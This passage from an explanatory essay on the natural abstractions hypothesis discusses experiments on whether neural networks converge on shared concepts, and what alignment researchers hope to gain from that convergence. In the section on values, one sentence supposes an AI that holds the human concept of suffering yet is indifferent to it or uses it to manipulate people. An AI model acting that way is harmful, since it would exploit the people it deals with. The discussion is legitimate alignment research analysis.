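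A cleaner experiment would vary the human contribution separately from the world. Suppose a simulated world contains objects that obey fixed physical laws and simulated narrators who describe them. The narrators' vocabulary is arbitrary and uses one word for physically different objects. Some networks learn only from the narration, which describes events in enough detail to work out the physics. Others, with different architectures, learn only from sensors that no narrator has aimed or labelled.

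If both kinds of network group the objects by their physical behaviour, the physical world explains the agreement. If the narration-trained networks group them by the narrators' words and the sensor-trained ones don't, agreement among today's language models could be mostly cultural. Varying the sensors would also test whether the sensor-trained networks agree with one another. They might converge on concepts the narrators don't have, which would support 1a but not 1d.

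### Testing natural latents themselves

*Natural Latents* cites Huh's study as part of the "ample empirical evidence" that concepts converge. But none of the similarity measures above tests mediation or redundancy. Two networks can have nearly identical geometry even if no feature in either is a natural latent.

Wentworth has run a few rough tests. He learned little from one on a simple classifier of handwritten digits, because a handful of misclassified or barely classified images dominated the results. In a later test, on small networks that generate images, he found settings at which two separately trained networks produced approximately the same image, then measured how small changes to each network's internal variables changed the image. Roughly the same changes to the image were possible in both networks. He also found that distant parts of an image depended strongly on the same few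 internal directions, and otherwise responded to small changes nearly independently.

That is close to what the theory predicts, but it concerned small changes to simple images, and Wentworth described it as heuristic testing, without predictions carefully derived from the theory. *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024) describes a more ambitious attempt, in which he and Lorell spent three or four months trying to build an image editor that would change natural latents inside a standard image generator. They hoped the edits would correspond to human concepts, such as moving one person's head. It "did not work very well", and they later considered the project a major mistake because it taught them so little. They had used the quickest method at every step, so the failure could reflect the method as much as the theory. Wentworth said the project succeeded about as well as his earlier experiment with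 small image-generating networks, which he had judged by a much lower standard. Several weeks of applying the theory to fluid mechanics also produced nothing notable.

No published study seems to have measured the mediation and redundancy errors of features in a large trained network. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth describes a programme that would come close by training networks with several architectures on data from physical systems, finding out what they represent, and checking whether those representations converge. He calls the area "wide open" and says he understands it less well than the mathematics of physical systems. In the winter of 2025–26, Robert Adragna, a fellow working on agent foundations, was still asking what it would take to test the hypothesis empirically.

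The theory predicts that features with small errors should be easier to compute from other networks than features that are equally useful for prediction but have large errors. Ordinary similarity scores don't test this. A test could use two distant parts of a scene as the observables and estimate both errors for many features of one network. If the errors made no difference, natural latents would explain little about convergence, even if networks did converge. The hard part is estimating conditional mutual information for images, which requires either a lot of data or a good generative model.

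### What alignment researchers hope to gain

If AI systems share human concepts, people may be able to interpret the systems' internal states. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a system to describe a language model's internal state in ordinary language. A second part of the system reconstructs the state from the description, and the accuracy of the reconstruction shows how much information the description preserved. A good reconstruction is encouraging, but a human reader might still interpret the words differently from how the system uses them.

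Wentworth's larger hope is to "retarget the search", which means finding the part of an AI system that represents its goal and replacing it with a pointer to a concept that researchers choose from the system's internal model. The Shallow Review's page *Natural abstractions* lists this as one of the main ways the research could help, and estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on natural abstractions full time. The plan needs both a readable concept and a separate component that aims at it, and convergence would provide evidence only for the concept.

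Agreement among AI systems might not help people to interpret them either. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, point out that two models could converge on a distinction for which humans have no concept. Researchers might be able to locate it, switch it on and off, and measure its effects without being able to say what it represents. They argue formally that an idealised model has more possible internal distinctions than there are finite descriptions. This doesn't show much about actual networks, which store numbers with finite precision and so have finitely many states. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that whether trained models use such distinctions is an empirical question. Claim 1c implies that humans could learn them, unless they were too complex for a human brain.

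Shared concepts also wouldn't guarantee shared values. A heater and a refrigerator both need to measure temperature, but one uses the measurement to warm and the other to cool. An AI system could have exactly the human concept of suffering and still be indifferent to suffering, or use the concept to manipulate people. Mediation and redundancy determine which variables a mind can share with others, but not which values of those variables it prefers.

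Wentworth makes a related distinction between the things people care about and human values themselves. He once put the probability that the things people care about are natural abstractions at 85% or more, but he was less certain about values, partly because they differ so much between cultures. A commenter on the 2025 update doubted the claim even for some of the things people care about, since concepts such as love and humour may be natural for human minds but much less so for an AI. An AI that has to predict people would still have reason to model what they love and laugh at. The commenter's other objection is harder to answer. How people's values would change as they learned more and reflected may depend on the design of the human mind, so a system with a different design could start from the same concepts and extend them differently.

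Having a powerful system optimize for a concept also tests the concept in unusual cases. Two networks may match on which of a thousand Wikipedia pictures are most alike, but a system that searches for the best possible example of "a happy person" may find something unlike any of those pictures. As in the example of the broken cable, agreement on ordinary cases doesn't guarantee agreement on cases that both agents considered very unlikely.
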